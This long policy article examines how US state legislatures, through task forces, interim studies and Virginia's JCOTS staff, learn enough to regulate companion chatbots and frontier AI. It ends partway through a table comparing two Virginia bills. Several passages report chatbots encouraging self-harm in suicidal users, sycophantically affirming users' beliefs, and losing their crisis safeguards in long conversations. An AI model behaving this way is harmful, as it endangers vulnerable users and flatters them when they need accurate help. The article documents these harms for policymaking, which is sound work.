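# How US state legislatures build the expertise to regulate fast-moving AI products

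## What state legislators need to know about AI products, and what they have to learn with

US state legislatures write the law on most everyday matters, including consumer protection, insurance, schools, the licensing of doctors and therapists, and when an injured person can sue. Every state legislature except Nebraska's has two chambers, usually a House and a Senate. The fifty legislatures have 7,386 seats in total, according to Ballotpedia's *State legislative term limits*. Congress has passed little law on artificial intelligence (AI), so state legislators write most of the country's AI law. Most of them have no technical background, many have another job, and the products they regulate can change several times between sessions.

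### How a bill becomes law

A legislator introduces a bill and is called its author, but a staff lawyer, an interest group or a company may have drafted the text. The chamber's leadership refers the bill to the committee that handles its subject. In many states the committee's chair can kill the bill by never scheduling a hearing. At a hearing, the author explains the bill and supporters and opponents testify, often for only a few minutes each, before the members vote to advance, change or stop it. The biggest changes often come as a substitute, a complete replacement text that the author has usually negotiated with opponents in private. Other members may see it only shortly before they vote.

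A bill that passes committee goes to a vote of the whole chamber, then through the same process in the other chamber. If the two chambers pass different texts, either one must accept the other's version or a conference committee with members from both must agree on a common one. The governor then signs or vetoes the bill; in most states, it becomes law if the governor does nothing. Fewer than 15% of bills get that far, according to *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Legislation*, a tracking page from the government-relations firm MultiState.

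All of this happens during the regular session. The months between sessions are the interim, when legislators pass no bills but their committees can study a subject and hear witnesses at greater length. Its length varies by state. Texas, Montana, Nevada and North Dakota hold one regular session every two years, in odd-numbered years, so a chatbot bill that failed in North Dakota in spring 2025 has to wait until 2027. Most other states run two-year cycles with a session each year. Of the 44 that entered the second year of a cycle in 2026, MultiState counts 23 that let unfinished bills carry over from 2025. In the other 21, legislators had to file their bills again.

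A legislature can also decide that it doesn't yet know enough. In its 2026 session, Virginia's General Assembly sent two chatbot bills, HB 635 and SB 796, by letter to the Joint Commission on Technology and Science (JCOTS), a state body that studies technology for legislators. In response, JCOTS published *AI Chatbots* (2026) that August. The report is a good guide to what a legislator would have to find out.

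### Four kinds of knowledge

Both Virginia bills dealt with emotional harm from chatbots, and SB 796 explicitly mentioned companion chatbots. JCOTS defines a companion chatbot as one "designed and marketed specifically to offer emotional support or social interaction." Replika and Character.AI are well-known examples. Some state laws cover any chatbot that people use for those purposes.

Several deaths put these products on legislators' agenda. In 2024 a 14-year-old boy killed himself after forming a relationship with a Character.AI chatbot, which his family said had encouraged him. The family sued, and the company agreed to settle (Tulfo and Liu, 2026, *States Step in Where Congress Stalls on AI Safeguards for Kids*). In 2025 Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, died by suicide, and his parents allege that ChatGPT told him to end his life. By November 2025 OpenAI, ChatGPT's maker, faced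 five wrongful-death suits, according to JCOTS. In June 2026 Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI, alleging among other things that a gunman had sought ChatGPT's advice before killing two people at Florida State University. State Senator Steve Padilla, who wrote California's companion chatbot law, SB 243, told Tulfo and Liu that the issue hit close to home after Raine's death. Representative Lisa Callan, who sponsored a similar law in Washington State, HB 2225, said to them that "lives are being lost, so we have to act".

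A legislator writing a bill on an AI product needs to know how the product works, what harm it does, what the law allows, and whether the proposed remedy would help. Legislators can be well informed on one of these questions and know little about another. Engineers can explain the product, clinicians the harm, and lawyers the law, but often nobody can yet say whether the remedy would help.

Legislators need to know how a chatbot works. It runs on a large language model, a program that has learned statistical patterns from enormous amounts of text and builds its replies by predicting likely words. Even its developers don't know in advance how it will answer a given prompt. They therefore can't guarantee that it will never give a kind of reply that a bill forbids, but a bill can require testing and safeguards. Developers also tune models partly on people's ratings of their answers, which JCOTS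 says leads to sycophancy, a tendency to affirm whatever the user believes.

The technology also makes it hard to say which products a law should cover. In a 2025 British survey of teenagers that JCOTS cites, 79% had used an AI companion, but the "companion" they preferred was ChatGPT, a general-purpose product. The UK's AI Security Institute found that only 5% of people who turned to AI for emotional support used a chatbot marketed for companionship. JCOTS concludes that the distinction between companion and general-purpose chatbots has no policy value. That seems a little too strong, since the same report cites a test with adolescent mental health emergencies in which general-purpose chatbots responded appropriately more than 80% of the time and companion chatbots did so only 22.2% of the time. A law that covers only marketed companions would reach the riskier products but miss most use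 of AI for companionship. A broad definition has a drawback too. Aden Hizkias of the Chamber of Progress, a trade group, objected that a federal bill's definition of a chatbot would cover AI tutors and language-learning bots.

**What harm it does.** The evidence for the gravest harms so far comes from small samples, lawsuits and press reports. For one 2026 study in JCOTS's review, researchers read more than 390,000 messages from the chat logs of 19 people who reported severe psychological harm after long chatbot use. When these users disclosed suicidal thoughts, the chatbots discouraged self-harm in 56.4% of cases and facilitated or encouraged it in almost 10%. But the 19 were in the study because they had reported harm, so the figures can't show how often an ordinary user would get such a reply. There is stronger evidence for a milder harm. Another team assigned a representative sample of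 3,000 people to different kinds of chatbot, a much better design for establishing cause, and found that those with a sycophantic one were less satisfied with their real-world social interactions.

Legislators also have to weigh the benefits. Some small studies found less loneliness, depression or anxiety among users over days or weeks. In one trial of chatbots built to treat mental health conditions, symptoms had improved after two months, but the benefit was negligible by the third month.

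**What the law allows.** A legislator has to know which harms are already covered by existing law on negligence, defective products and deceptive marketing. They also need to know how far the First Amendment protects a chatbot's output as speech, a question courts have not settled. JCOTS advises Virginia to regulate design features and leave content alone, which should raise fewer free-speech problems. Federal law is another constraint. Under the Constitution, a valid federal statute preempts, or overrides, a state law that conflicts with it. Congress can also preempt state law expressly, by writing into a statute that states may not regulate a subject. Even the prospect of federal action affects drafting. JCOTS reports that several states concentrated on minors in 2026 because a White House order against burdensome state AI laws exempted child safety.

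Legislators know least about whether the remedies work, and JCOTS describes the policy solutions on offer as "untested". California's SB 243, for example, requires chatbots to disclose that they aren't human, providers to recognize signs of suicidal thinking and direct users to help, and companies to filter sexually explicit content for minors. Users who know they are talking to a machine can still grow attached to it because, as JCOTS explains, people respond to social cues such as language almost automatically. Crisis safeguards can fail in long conversations, which some research also links to delusional spirals. Special protection for minors depends on knowing who is a minor, and the available methods range from asking for a birthdate, which a child can make up, to collecting a driver's license, which raises privacy concerns for everyone.

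### Time, pay and staff

How much a legislature can learn depends first on how long it meets. Alabama's legislature has 30 legislative days within 105 calendar days, and Alaska's has 90 calendar days, according to the National Conference of State Legislatures (NCSL) table *Legislator Income and State Income/Cost of Living* (2024). Wyoming's constitution allows 40 legislative days in odd-numbered years and 20 in even-numbered years (Squire 2017). Legislators have to handle the budget and every other subject of state government in that time.

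Pay decides whether legislators can treat the work as their occupation. NCSL's *Full and Part Time Legislatures* (2024) sorts the states into three broad groups. On average, members of full-time legislatures spend 84% of a full-time job on legislative work, including campaigning, and earn $82,358, and each legislature has 1,250 staff. For part-time legislatures the figures are 57%, $18,449 and 160 staff, and hybrids fall in between. The estimates of working time come from a 2014 survey, so they are rough by now. Staff numbers nationally peaked in 1996 and have since declined. NCSL's 2021 census counted a little over 33,000 staff, nearly a quarter of them in the three largest legislatures. However, the census also shows that session-only hires fell from 37% of all staff in 1979 to 15%, partly because legislatures converted such jobs into full-time ones. This favors learning, because permanent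 employees can keep working on a subject between sessions.

Legislatures also lose knowledge when members leave. Of the 6,137 seats up for election in 2026, only 5,064 had an incumbent running, and 180 of those incumbents lost their primaries, according to *Republican incumbents lost primaries at twice the race of democrats* (Ryan, 2026). So even before the November election, about a fifth of the seats were set to change hands, though some of the new members will have come from the other chamber. In Wyoming, which has some of the shortest sessions and smallest staffs in the country, 14 of the 54 incumbents who ran lost their primaries.

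Sixteen states also have term limits, which apply to 28% of all state legislative seats. Nebraska's senators must leave after two consecutive four-year terms, but an amendment on the November 2026 ballot would allow a third. Senator Robert Dover argued that the change would let members serve when "they're most knowledgeable and effective", as CSG Midwest's *Term-limits changes on November 2026 ballots in two Midwest states* (2025) reports. His argument has some force for AI, where a member may need a session or two just to learn the vocabulary, but even long-serving members may not have learned about chatbots.

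Political scientists sum up most of these resources as legislative professionalism, and the usual measure is the Squire index, which Peverill Squire of the University of Missouri created more than three decades ago. It compares a state legislature with Congress on pay, days in session and staff per member, and takes the plain average of the three ratios:

Squire score = (state pay ÷ congressional pay + state days ÷ congressional days + state staff per member ÷ congressional staff per member) ÷ 3

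On the Squire Index, a score of 1 means parity with Congress. A legislature with half of Congress's pay, half its days in session and a tenth of its staff per member would score about 0.37, higher than most states. In the latest scores, for 2021, *A Squire Index Update* (Squire 2023) puts the median state at 0.235, California first at 0.732, North Dakota at 0.092 and New Hampshire last at 0.062.

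Pay and staffing differ widely between state legislatures. California pays its legislators $132,703 a year and North Dakota pays $592 a month, or about $7,100 a year, according to Ballotpedia's *Comparison of state legislative salaries*. Both add a daily allowance of more than $200. New Hampshire pays $100 a year and no allowance. In NCSL's 2021 census, California's 120 members had between 2,000 and 3,000 staff, or at least 16 each, while North Dakota's 141 members had fewer than 300, or about two each at most. A California legislator writing a bill on age verification can have a staff member spend a week learning how it works, while one in North Dakota will more likely have to ask a lobbyist, a state agency or a colleague in another state.

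Squire acknowledges that days in session are a weak point in the index. States report them differently, and in 2020 the pandemic kept some legislatures formally open for much longer than usual. When Squire averages the days over four years instead of two, New Hampshire's score more than doubles, to 0.149, and Wyoming drops to last place. Other measures exist, including spending per member. *Comparing Three Measures of Legislative Professionalism*, which replicates 18 recent articles, finds that the choice of measure makes little difference when researchers compare states at one point in time, but a good deal more when they follow states over many years. Any of these measures would be adequate for contrasting California with North Dakota.

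In the research Squire reviews, members of more professional legislatures introduce more bills on scientific questions, and their states are more inclined to adopt complex regulation, while less professional legislatures copy more of their bills and rely more on the executive branch to draft them. These are tendencies across many subjects. The index counts all employees equally, from committee analysts to doorkeepers, so a legislature could score well without anyone on staff who understands a language model.

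### Fast products and private data

More staff and longer sessions would still leave two difficulties. The first, which JCOTS calls the pacing problem, is that new products arrive faster than either regulation or rigorous evidence about them. A study of a 2022 chatbot may have little bearing on the same product in 2024, because the company has since changed the model, the features and the safety rules. Character.AI removed open-ended chat for users under 18 in 2025, while states were still drafting laws aimed at that use. JCOTS published a report on chatbots in 2025 and had to supplement it a year later.

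Information asymmetry is the gap between what companies know about their products and what anyone else can find out. A company can search its own logs to see how often users mention suicide and how the chatbot replies. Legislators and independent researchers have to work from surveys, volunteers' chat logs and court filings. Collecting these takes time, which makes the pacing problem worse, because the company may have replaced the product by the time they have an answer.

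JCOTS concludes from this that waiting for proof would be a mistake. It points to social media, where it says companies' voluntary commitments were largely ineffective and a lack of public data delayed intervention. It recommends laws that address the extreme harms now and require companies to disclose more. A legislature that acts on thin evidence may write the wrong remedy into law. That worry seems much weaker for a duty to report incidents, which is a small burden if it turns out to be unnecessary, than for a ban on a feature that lonely people may find helpful.

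Legislators' own views are harder to find. One small source is the Gongwer-Werth poll, a recurring anonymous survey of the Ohio General Assembly. The March 2, 2026 poll included six questions about AI and received 40 replies. Axios' *Ohio lawmakers use AI, but are unsure how to regulate it* reports that most respondents use AI in their legislative work and think it makes them more efficient. They were less sure about policy, with 38% undecided on whether government should use AI more and 39% on whether students should use it for schoolwork. Asked who should regulate AI, 73% of Democrats chose the federal government and 7% chose the states. Among Republicans, 28% chose the federal government, 40% chose the states, and 8% wanted no regulation.

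Only 40 of Ohio's 132 legislators answered the poll, and those who already use AI may well have been more likely to reply. The party percentages are consistent with replies from 15 Democrats and 25 Republicans, in which case the 7% of Democrats who favored state regulation would be one person. Legislators were asked for their opinions, not tested on their knowledge. Still, Ohio has a full-time legislature with the sixth-highest Squire score among the states, so a shortage of time and staff is unlikely to be the only reason so many members were undecided.

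## Interim studies and task forces

A legislature that wants to learn about a product before voting on it usually holds an interim study or sets up a task force. In an interim study, legislators hear invited witnesses on one subject. A task force is a temporary body that must study a subject and report on it, and it often has members from outside the legislature. In practice the two overlap. North Dakota gave two outsiders seats on an interim committee in 2026, and Kentucky's AI Task Force of 2025 spent most of its time hearing invited witnesses, as an interim study does.

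### Oklahoma: a study after a bill

Oklahoma's study of companion chatbots came after a bill on them. In February 2026 Senator Warren Hamilton presented SB 1521 to the Senate's Technology and Telecommunications Committee. The bill would have restricted minors' use of AI companion apps and fined companies that didn't verify users' ages. Hamilton cited Adam Raine's death as a reason for the bill, according to KGOU's *Bill limiting AI access for minors advances from Senate tech committee* (2026). The Senate passed the bill 43–0 in March, and the House passed an amended version 90–0 in April. PRIA's bill-tracking page, *Oklahoma SB 1521* (2026), lists no action after the amended bill returned to the Senate on April 29, so it seems to have died there.

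Hamilton also requested an interim study on the subject. The Senate's leader, the president pro tempore, approves such requests and assigns each one to a committee, whose chair decides whether and when to hold a hearing. The deadline for finishing 2026 studies was October 30, and the Senate promised to livestream every hearing, according to the Oklahoma Senate's *Pro Tem Paxton Approves Interim Study Requests for 2026 Legislative Interim* (2026).

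Many approved studies never get a hearing. The Oklahoma Senate's *Interim Studies* page lists 90 studies for 2026, but only 34 had a hearing date in November, according to the local newsletter GenXpletives (*Oklahoma Civics Class*, 2026). In the House, members requested 120 studies, the Speaker approved 92, and 67 got a date, though committees combined some of the others. Hamilton's study got its hearing on September 14, but a Senate study of data centers got no date.

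Hamilton apparently chose the witnesses too. In the transcript *Technology and Telecommunications 2nd REVISED* (2026), on the website Red Tape Recordings, the committee's chair opened the meeting and handed over to Hamilton to introduce "your two speakers". One was Ryan Montgomery, whom Hamilton called an ethical hacker and credited with exposing people who preyed on children through Roblox and Minecraft. The other was Jay Paul Gumm of the Oklahoma Institute for Child Advocacy. Montgomery, speaking by video link, began by describing how he had found a website for child abusers and copied its database.

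Hamilton said the study's purpose was to protect children, and both speakers suited it. But Hamilton introduced neither as someone who had built chatbots or done research on them, and a study with two speakers has little room for anyone who disagrees with the requester. Hamilton told the speakers and members to go beyond social companions if the problem turned out to be wider, which was sensible because most people who turn to AI for emotional support use general-purpose products.

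Hamilton praised the committee's vice chair, Senator Jech, for attending in the last months of a 12-year legislative career that term limits were ending. Jech, one of the committee's most senior members, won't be there in 2027 to use what the committee heard.

An Oklahoma study ends without a vote on any bill. The Senate has posted materials from this one, and the next visible result, if any, will be a new bill. Legislators had until December 4 to ask staff for a draft and have until January 14 to file it. They also have to decide whether to use one of their limited number of bills on AI. In HPPR's *Oklahoma holding back on AI regulations amid Trump's order* (2026), Representative Cody Maynard, the House author of SB 1521, describes being limited to eight bills a year. Maynard's own three AI bills, including one on chatbots and minors, passed the House in 2026 but stalled in the Senate.

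### North Dakota: a committee for the interim

North Dakota's legislators had no regular session in 2026 and could have studied AI for most of the year, but they didn't start until summer. Legislative Management, the group of legislators that oversees work between sessions, formed an Artificial Intelligence and Data Center Committee on June 25, which first met on July 15, according to the North Dakota Legislative Council's *Weekly Newsletter* (2026). The committee has five representatives, five senators and two citizen members. The citizens are Tony Clark, who runs the national association of state utility regulators, and Mark Hagerott, a former chancellor of the state's university system who has expertise in AI. Nine of the ten legislators are Republicans. A lawyer and a policy analyst from the legislature's staff support the committee.

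Representative Jonathan Warrey, who chairs the North Dakota committee, planned five meetings, including two field trips. Nobody has asked the committee for a bill. Senator David Hogue, who initiated the study, said the goal was to study the subject before the 2027 session, not necessarily to draft anything. "We need to know what other states and the federal government are doing," he said (North Dakota Monitor, *North Dakota lawmakers explore options for limited regulation of AI*).

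The first meeting was therefore largely a briefing on what other governments were doing. William Clark of NCSL reviewed the laws of Utah, Texas, California, Illinois and Colorado and explained that most states had regulated particular uses, such as chatbots, instead of AI as a whole. His colleague Barrie Tabin covered Congress and the White House. This seems a good use of a first meeting for a legislature with few staff, because someone else has already collected the material. But members learn little from a list of laws about whether any of them worked. Representative Todd Porter called many of the laws "unenforceable fences" and doubted that they would hold up in court.

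More than 70 people filled the room, and most of the 50 minutes of public comment concerned data centers, according to Dalrymple's newsletter (2026). Several speakers said nobody listens to them when a company builds one in their area. Data centers and chatbots raise different questions and call for different experts, and the committee has five meetings to cover both. One critic, quoted in North Dakota Monitor's *North Dakota lawmakers zero in on AI, data centers* (2026), thought the committee looked pro-industry and called it "almost like a PR stunt".

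Chatbots got more attention in August, when the committee took up AI in education. Three professors from Minot State University were on the agenda. Another witness, Bachmeier, warned that companies might look for new ways to keep students engaged with chatbot companions and called for basic prohibitions and safeguards, according to the minutes of the North Dakota Legislative Council (2026). Warrey also agreed to take written testimony, which interim committees in the state don't normally do. Staff link to the testimony in the minutes, so people who can't come to Bismarck can still contribute to the record.

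### Kentucky: testimony turned into recommendations

In 2025, a Kentucky resolution, SCR 142, proposed a task force of six legislators and nine people from state agencies, local government associations and two universities, but it failed when the session ended. On May 30, the Legislative Research Commission, the legislature's leadership body for interim work, set up a task force on the same issues, this time made up of legislators. It met monthly from June to November, and its co-chairs sent a memo to the commission on the day of the last meeting.

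*Report of the Artificial Intelligence Task Force* (Mays Bledsoe and Bray, 2025) lists who presented at each meeting. Seven of the 15 organizations were companies or business groups, including the Kentucky Chamber of Commerce, an electric utility, the National Retail Federation, the internet trade group NetChoice, the investment firm Founders Fund, and a nuclear fuel company that Founders Fund backs. Most of the rest were state bodies, including education agencies and the University of Kentucky. No company that makes chatbots presented. At the last meeting, where the members approved the findings, a vendor presented its data protection platform, which it also promotes for tracking contraband phones in prisons.

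In their memo, Mays Bledsoe and Bray call the findings and recommendations "restatements of compelling testimony" and say that the list isn't exhaustive. Several of the ten recommendations trace back to particular witnesses. University of Kentucky professors said the task force could help them most by getting them data, and Mays Bledsoe and Bray recommend exploring shared use of Medicaid data with state research universities. The Chamber worried about a patchwork of state laws, and another recommendation is for Kentucky's members of Congress to work on its costs for small businesses.

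The task force took up less of the testimony on chatbots. At the October meeting, Representative Lisa Willner and the director of a social workers' association explained that chatbots used for therapy don't have the duties of confidentiality and mandatory reporting that licensed therapists have. They also described minors who had harmed themselves after talking to a chatbot. Willner offered five recommendations for a future bill, but the task force did not mention chatbots in its own ten. In the closest ones, it asks the legislature to "acknowledge" that AI may harm minors and may affect licensed professions, and to consider policies for protecting minors on social media platforms.

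A restatement also passes on unchecked claims. For example, the memo repeats NetChoice's figures for the jobs and wages that data centers bring, but doesn't compare them with any other estimate. A legislator preparing to negotiate a bill could still use the memo to learn who cares about AI in Kentucky and what they want, but it would be much less help in deciding which of the witnesses was right.

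One recommendation is to create a work group of governments, schools, health care providers, industry and citizens to identify needs and collect data. The task force's own assignment, received in May, had nearly the same wording.

### Task forces with outside members

Nobody seems to keep a current count of states with an AI study body. MultiState's *States Studying AI* covers 28 states, but its entries stop in spring 2024, so it misses later bodies such as Mississippi's. It also defines study broadly. The entries for 11 states include an order or directive from the governor, often about the government's own use of AI, and in other states, such as Georgia and Utah, a legislative committee had only held a meeting. New York is listed even though Governor Kathy Hochul vetoed its study commission. More than half the states had therefore made some official inquiry by 2024, but fewer had a dedicated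 body.

The best comparison of how legislators design these bodies is *Legislative Approaches to Artificial Intelligence Advisory Bodies* (Rowell, 2026), from the Kansas Health Institute, a nonpartisan research group. It reviews 16 bills and resolutions from 13 states and territories, nearly all considered in 2025. The accompanying table (Kansas Health Institute, 2026) lists four as enacted, in Guam, Maryland, Mississippi and West Virginia, six as failed and six as pending. The four enactments understate the number of bodies that resulted, because Kentucky's failed resolution still led to a task force and Virginia's legislature had folded its bill into another that became law.

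**Membership.** Most of the bills combine legislators, state officials and outside experts. Alaska's would have only legislators. Maryland's workgroup includes seats for e-commerce, biotechnology, real estate, health care, civil rights and consumer groups. Who votes matters more than the number of seats, as two enacted bodies and Kansas's failed HB 2592 show.

| Body | Members with a vote | Members without a vote | Reports and expiry | Outcome |
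|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mississippi, SB 2426 | Two legislators, five state officials | People from education, health care, workforce development and private business | Yearly by December 1; ends December 31, 2027 | Enacted March 2025 |
| West Virginia, HB 3187 | State officials, industry and other outside representatives | Two legislators | Yearly by July 1, through 2027 | Enacted April 2025 |
| Kansas, HB 2592 | Six legislators | Four officials or appointees of state bodies, one technology expert | First report by December 31, 2026; ends January 1, 2028 | Died in committee, 2026 |

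On Mississippi's task force, officials outnumber legislators five to two, and any recommendation needs a majority of the members present. The task force's subjects include how state agencies use AI, so the agencies have a large say in advice about themselves. In West Virginia, industry has a vote, but the legislators who would have to pass the resulting bills do not. The Kansas Legislature's *House Bill No. 2592* (2026) would have left the decision to legislators but given them only one member chosen for technical knowledge. That member could have been an expert in AI, cybersecurity or "advanced technology", and so might not have known much about chatbots.

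Kansas HB 2592 got a hearing in February 2026 but missed the deadline for leaving committee. The state already had an informal AI task force, though. Representative Sean Willcott described it to the committee as a non-voting group that builds a knowledge base for legislators, with members from state government, higher education and private companies. Committee members asked whether it was representative and open enough. An informal group is easy to start, but without a statute, outsiders can't be sure who belongs to it or when it will report.

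Rowell found that most of the bodies have very broad assignments. Mississippi's must consider privacy, testing, ethics, liability, bias, copyright, government use and the state's funding strategy. Several, including West Virginia's and Virginia's, must define AI. The institute's summaries of the 16 texts don't mention companion chatbots. With a handful of meetings a year, a body like this will probably give its members a general education in AI, which they may well need, but little that would help them write a clause on suicidal users.

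Most bodies last 12 to 24 months, and many end by July 2027. Maryland's lasts longest, at four years. A time limit forces a report, but it also breaks up the group just as its members have learned the subject. Virginia's JCOTS is a permanent alternative. Hendrix (2026) interviewed its chief policy analyst in *Virginia Eyes AI Chatbot Rules as Observable Risks Warrant Action*. A fixed end date can also pass before the legislature creates the body. Alaska's proposed task force would have expired on February 2, 2026, but the resolution to create it was still pending when the institute published its table on February 13.

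All the bodies are advisory and can't make or enforce rules. The institute's table also lists no power to demand data from companies. A task force on chatbots would have to rely on what companies chose to tell it, so it would do little to reduce the information asymmetry. Some bodies can do more than report. Mississippi's, for example, may draft changes to the state code. That could help a legislature with few lawyers, because members drafting a statute have to settle definitions and exceptions that a recommendation can leave open.

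### California: from an expert report to a statute

California has the clearest case of expert advice turning into AI law, although the governor convened the experts and the legislature had no part in choosing them. In September 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a bill sponsored by several advocacy groups. It would have required developers of the largest AI models to adopt safety protocols against catastrophic harm, such as help with building biological weapons, and to be able to shut a model down. Newsom objected that the bill regulated models based on their size and cost, regardless of their use, and asked a group of experts to develop evidence-based guardrails.

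Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, and Jennifer Tour Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley, led the group that produced the *California Report on Frontier AI Policy*. The group published a draft in March 2025, took public comments, and released the final version in June. "Frontier" models are the most capable general-purpose ones. The report took no position on any bill. It recommended that developers disclose more about their safety practices, that the state protect whistleblowers and collect reports of incidents, and that outsiders be able to evaluate models. It also advised against using computing power alone to decide which developers to regulate.

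Senator Scott Wiener, who had written SB 1047, introduced its successor, SB 53, early in 2025. At first the bill mainly protected whistleblowers and planned a public computing cluster. In July, after the final report, Wiener added requirements to publish safety protocols and report incidents, which he said were based on the group's recommendations. Newsom signed the bill that September.

SB 53 includes the recommendations on disclosure, incidents and whistleblowers, though some in a narrow form. Large frontier developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. All frontier developers must publish a transparency report with each new model and notify the state's Office of Emergency Services of critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days. The whistleblower protection is strongest for employees whose work concerns such risks.

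Outside evaluation made it into SB 53 in the weakest form. Developers have to disclose how far they used third-party evaluators, but they don't have to use any. Illinois went further in 2026 with a law that requires annual independent audits. SB 53 kept a computing-power threshold for deciding which developers to regulate and added a threshold of $500 million in annual revenue for the heavier duties.

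The expert group probably influenced SB 53 less than the order of events suggests. SB 1047 had already contained incident reporting, whistleblower protection and third-party audits, and SB 53 protected whistleblowers before the group published its draft report. The group contributed partly by sorting these ideas, favoring disclosure over SB 1047's more demanding requirements. Its report also made SB 53 harder to veto, since it would have been awkward for Governor Newsom to reject a bill that followed advice he had asked for. But SB 53 was also weaker than SB 1047, and Newsom might have signed something like it without a report.

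This path would be hard for most states to copy. California could call on leading AI researchers at its own universities, and it had a legislator with a bill ready to amend within weeks of the report. North Dakota can instead borrow from the resulting bill, SB 53, which William Clark summarized in his briefing to the state's interim committee.

### Do these bodies just postpone decisions?

A legislator who doesn't want to vote on a bill can propose studying it instead, and members who object to the delay will then seem to oppose learning about the issue. The record gives some support to critics who see studies as a way to delay. In 2023, according to MultiState, Oklahoma's governor created a task force on AI in state government, a House committee held a bipartisan study of AI, and a Senate committee was assigned its own. Nearly all the state's AI bills still failed in 2026, though a law on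 AI in schools was one of the few exceptions. One duty of West Virginia's task force is to advise on whether it should continue, and its members will probably recommend that it does.

But legislation that moves slowly after a study may be slow for other reasons. Both chambers of Oklahoma's legislature had passed versions of SB 1521 without a dissenting vote before Hamilton held the September study. If the bill died because the Senate never held a final vote, more knowledge probably wouldn't have saved it. The study looks more like a way to keep the subject under discussion until 2027.

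Texas studied AI before passing a major law on it. The legislature created an AI advisory council in 2023, and the House set up a select committee on AI in 2024. Representative Giovanni Capriglione, who had sponsored the bill creating the council, was already preparing further legislation in late 2023. In 2025 the state passed his AI law, which requires some disclosures, prohibits certain uses and lets the attorney general enforce it. Colorado's legislature used a task force to reconsider a law it had already passed. Texas and California each had a legislator who wanted to pass a bill and could use the report. Having such a legislator probably predicts success better than the study body's membership or powers, though two cases are thin evidence, and Capriglione might have written much the same law without either inquiry.

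No one seems to have published the share of AI study bodies' recommendations that legislatures enact. It would be hard to measure, because someone would have to decide whether a report caused a later bill to pass and whether a weakened version of a recommendation counts. Recommendations like Kentucky's, most of which ask legislators to "consider" or "acknowledge" something, can't really be scored. A state that wants to check its own record could ask its task force for draft bill text, or at least for recommendations specific enough to tell whether the legislature enacted them.

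The other common complaint is that these bodies favor people with the time to attend. Members are usually people whose employers will pay for their hours. Maryland doesn't pay the members of its workgroup, and Texas's failed bill would not even have reimbursed expenses. Kentucky's witness list fits the complaint fairly well, since companies and trade groups have staff whose job is to testify. North Dakota's first meeting doesn't fit it, because the room was filled mostly by residents worried about data centers near their homes. They came because they knew a data center would affect them and could find others with the same worry. A lonely teenager attached to a chatbot is in a very different position and is unlikely to testify. A committee that wants to know about such users has to look for them through clinicians, schools or the companies' records.

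## Permanent research staff inside the legislature

Unlike a task force, which disbands when its report is due, permanent staff can return to a subject, correct their earlier work, and tell new members what the legislature has already learned. They can also start studying a product before anyone has filed a bill about it. Virginia has permanent technology staff at JCOTS, the commission that produced the chatbot reports.

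JCOTS has 12 members, seven from the House of Delegates and five from the Senate. Until 2024 it had no employees of its own. Lawyers from the Division of Legislative Services, the legislature's central staff office, supported its meetings, and outsiders did most of the explaining. JCOTS's *Annual Report of Activities* (2024) describes the members' introduction to AI that July. Two doctoral students on a summer fellowship explained machine learning, a senior director of public policy at Microsoft spoke about trust in AI, and two lawyers reviewed AI law on behalf of a group of private colleges. All of them may have done it well, but Microsoft sells AI and had an interest in whether legislators trusted it.

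HB 1199, a law introduced by the commission's chair, Delegate Cliff Hayes, and passed that year, let the commission hire two people. Jodi Kuhn became executive director in September, and Kira Allmann, an anthropologist, started as chief policy analyst in November. They are still the only full-time staff. Allmann told Hendrix that she is a "policy generalist" who mostly synthesizes other people's research. She often moves to an unrelated topic after finishing a report.

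### What two people produced in a year

JCOTS sorts its work into five levels of effort: a short brief, a "snapshot" (an overview of a topic), a bill study, a limited study and a full research study. According to JCOTS's *Annual Report* (2025), the commission met five times in 2025, heard ten outside experts and received eight staff reports. However, the report describes six meetings, two of them numbered 4. Members voted on 18 recommendations and endorsed ten as bills and one as a budget amendment. Seven of the ten bills seem to have come from a single study on AI in health care.

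That is a lot for two people, but an endorsement only means the commission wants a bill introduced. Most of Virginia's AI bills failed or stalled in the 2026 session, so the eleven endorsements are a poor measure of how much of the work became law.

The staff also had to turn work away. Legislators sent JCOTS ten bills in 2025. Kuhn grouped the eligible ones into four topics and told members there was time for three. The members chose labels for AI-generated content, software that sets rents, and the organization of the attorney general's office. Legislators who want the attorney general to enforce a chatbot law need to know whether anyone in the office could do it. Permanent staff are useful for this kind of question because a visiting AI expert would be unlikely to know much about how the office is organized. Kuhn found that it had no section for emerging technology and divided the work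 among three other sections. She recommended a dedicated section with lawyers and support staff, and the commission endorsed a budget request for one.

Extensive research didn't always lead to agreement. The biggest project of 2025, on broadband affordability, took ten months and included original data analysis by university researchers. Kuhn presented six recommendations, and members asked mainly about the cost. The commission endorsed none of them and passed five to another state council.

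In November 2024 Kuhn asked JCOTS to support a request for two more employees, citing five other Virginia commissions with 3 to 11 staff each. Members agreed, and endorsed two more posts again in December 2025, but JCOTS still had only two full-time staff in September 2026. Kuhn expected to have time for one full study and several shorter pieces that year.

### Two chatbot bills and a request for more study

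Two staff members, Allmann and Kuhn, began the chatbot work in 2025 because they thought the subject might matter to legislators. In June, JCOTS published a snapshot that sorted chatbots into assistants, agents and companions, and covered health and well-being, privacy, security, transparency, jobs and democratic culture. It ended with questions for legislators and did not recommend a bill. When Allmann presented it that August, members asked about disclosure requirements and the risks of using chatbots for mental health support.

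Two of the chatbot bills in the 2026 session later went to JCOTS. Delegate Michelle Lopes Maldonado, a Democrat and former technology lawyer who had served on JCOTS in 2025, introduced HB 635. Senator Tara Durant, a Republican, introduced SB 796. Durant's bill originally required companies to verify that users of companion chatbots were adults, according to VPAP's *Artificial Intelligence Companion Chatbots and Minors Act* (2026). The later version dropped that requirement. JCOTS compares the two bills as follows:

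| | HB 635 | SB 796, later version |
|---|---|---|
| Who must comply | Anyone who offers a companion chatbot in Virginia | Operators with at least 500,000 monthly users worldwide |
| Which chatbots | Those that simulate a sustained human-like relationship | Most chatbots that hold open-ended conversations |
| Minors | No companion chatbot capable of, for example, encouraging self-harm or sexual conversation | No specific rules, despite the title |
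| Suicide risk | Detect it and refer the user to crisis resources | Show crisis messages and try to notify emergency services within 24 hours |
| Incidents | Publish an anonymized catalog and quarterly figures | Report deaths, suicide attempts and severe injuries to the attorney general within 15 days |
| Enforcement | Existing consumer protection law | Penalties of up to $50,000 per violation per day, and lawsuits by people harmed |

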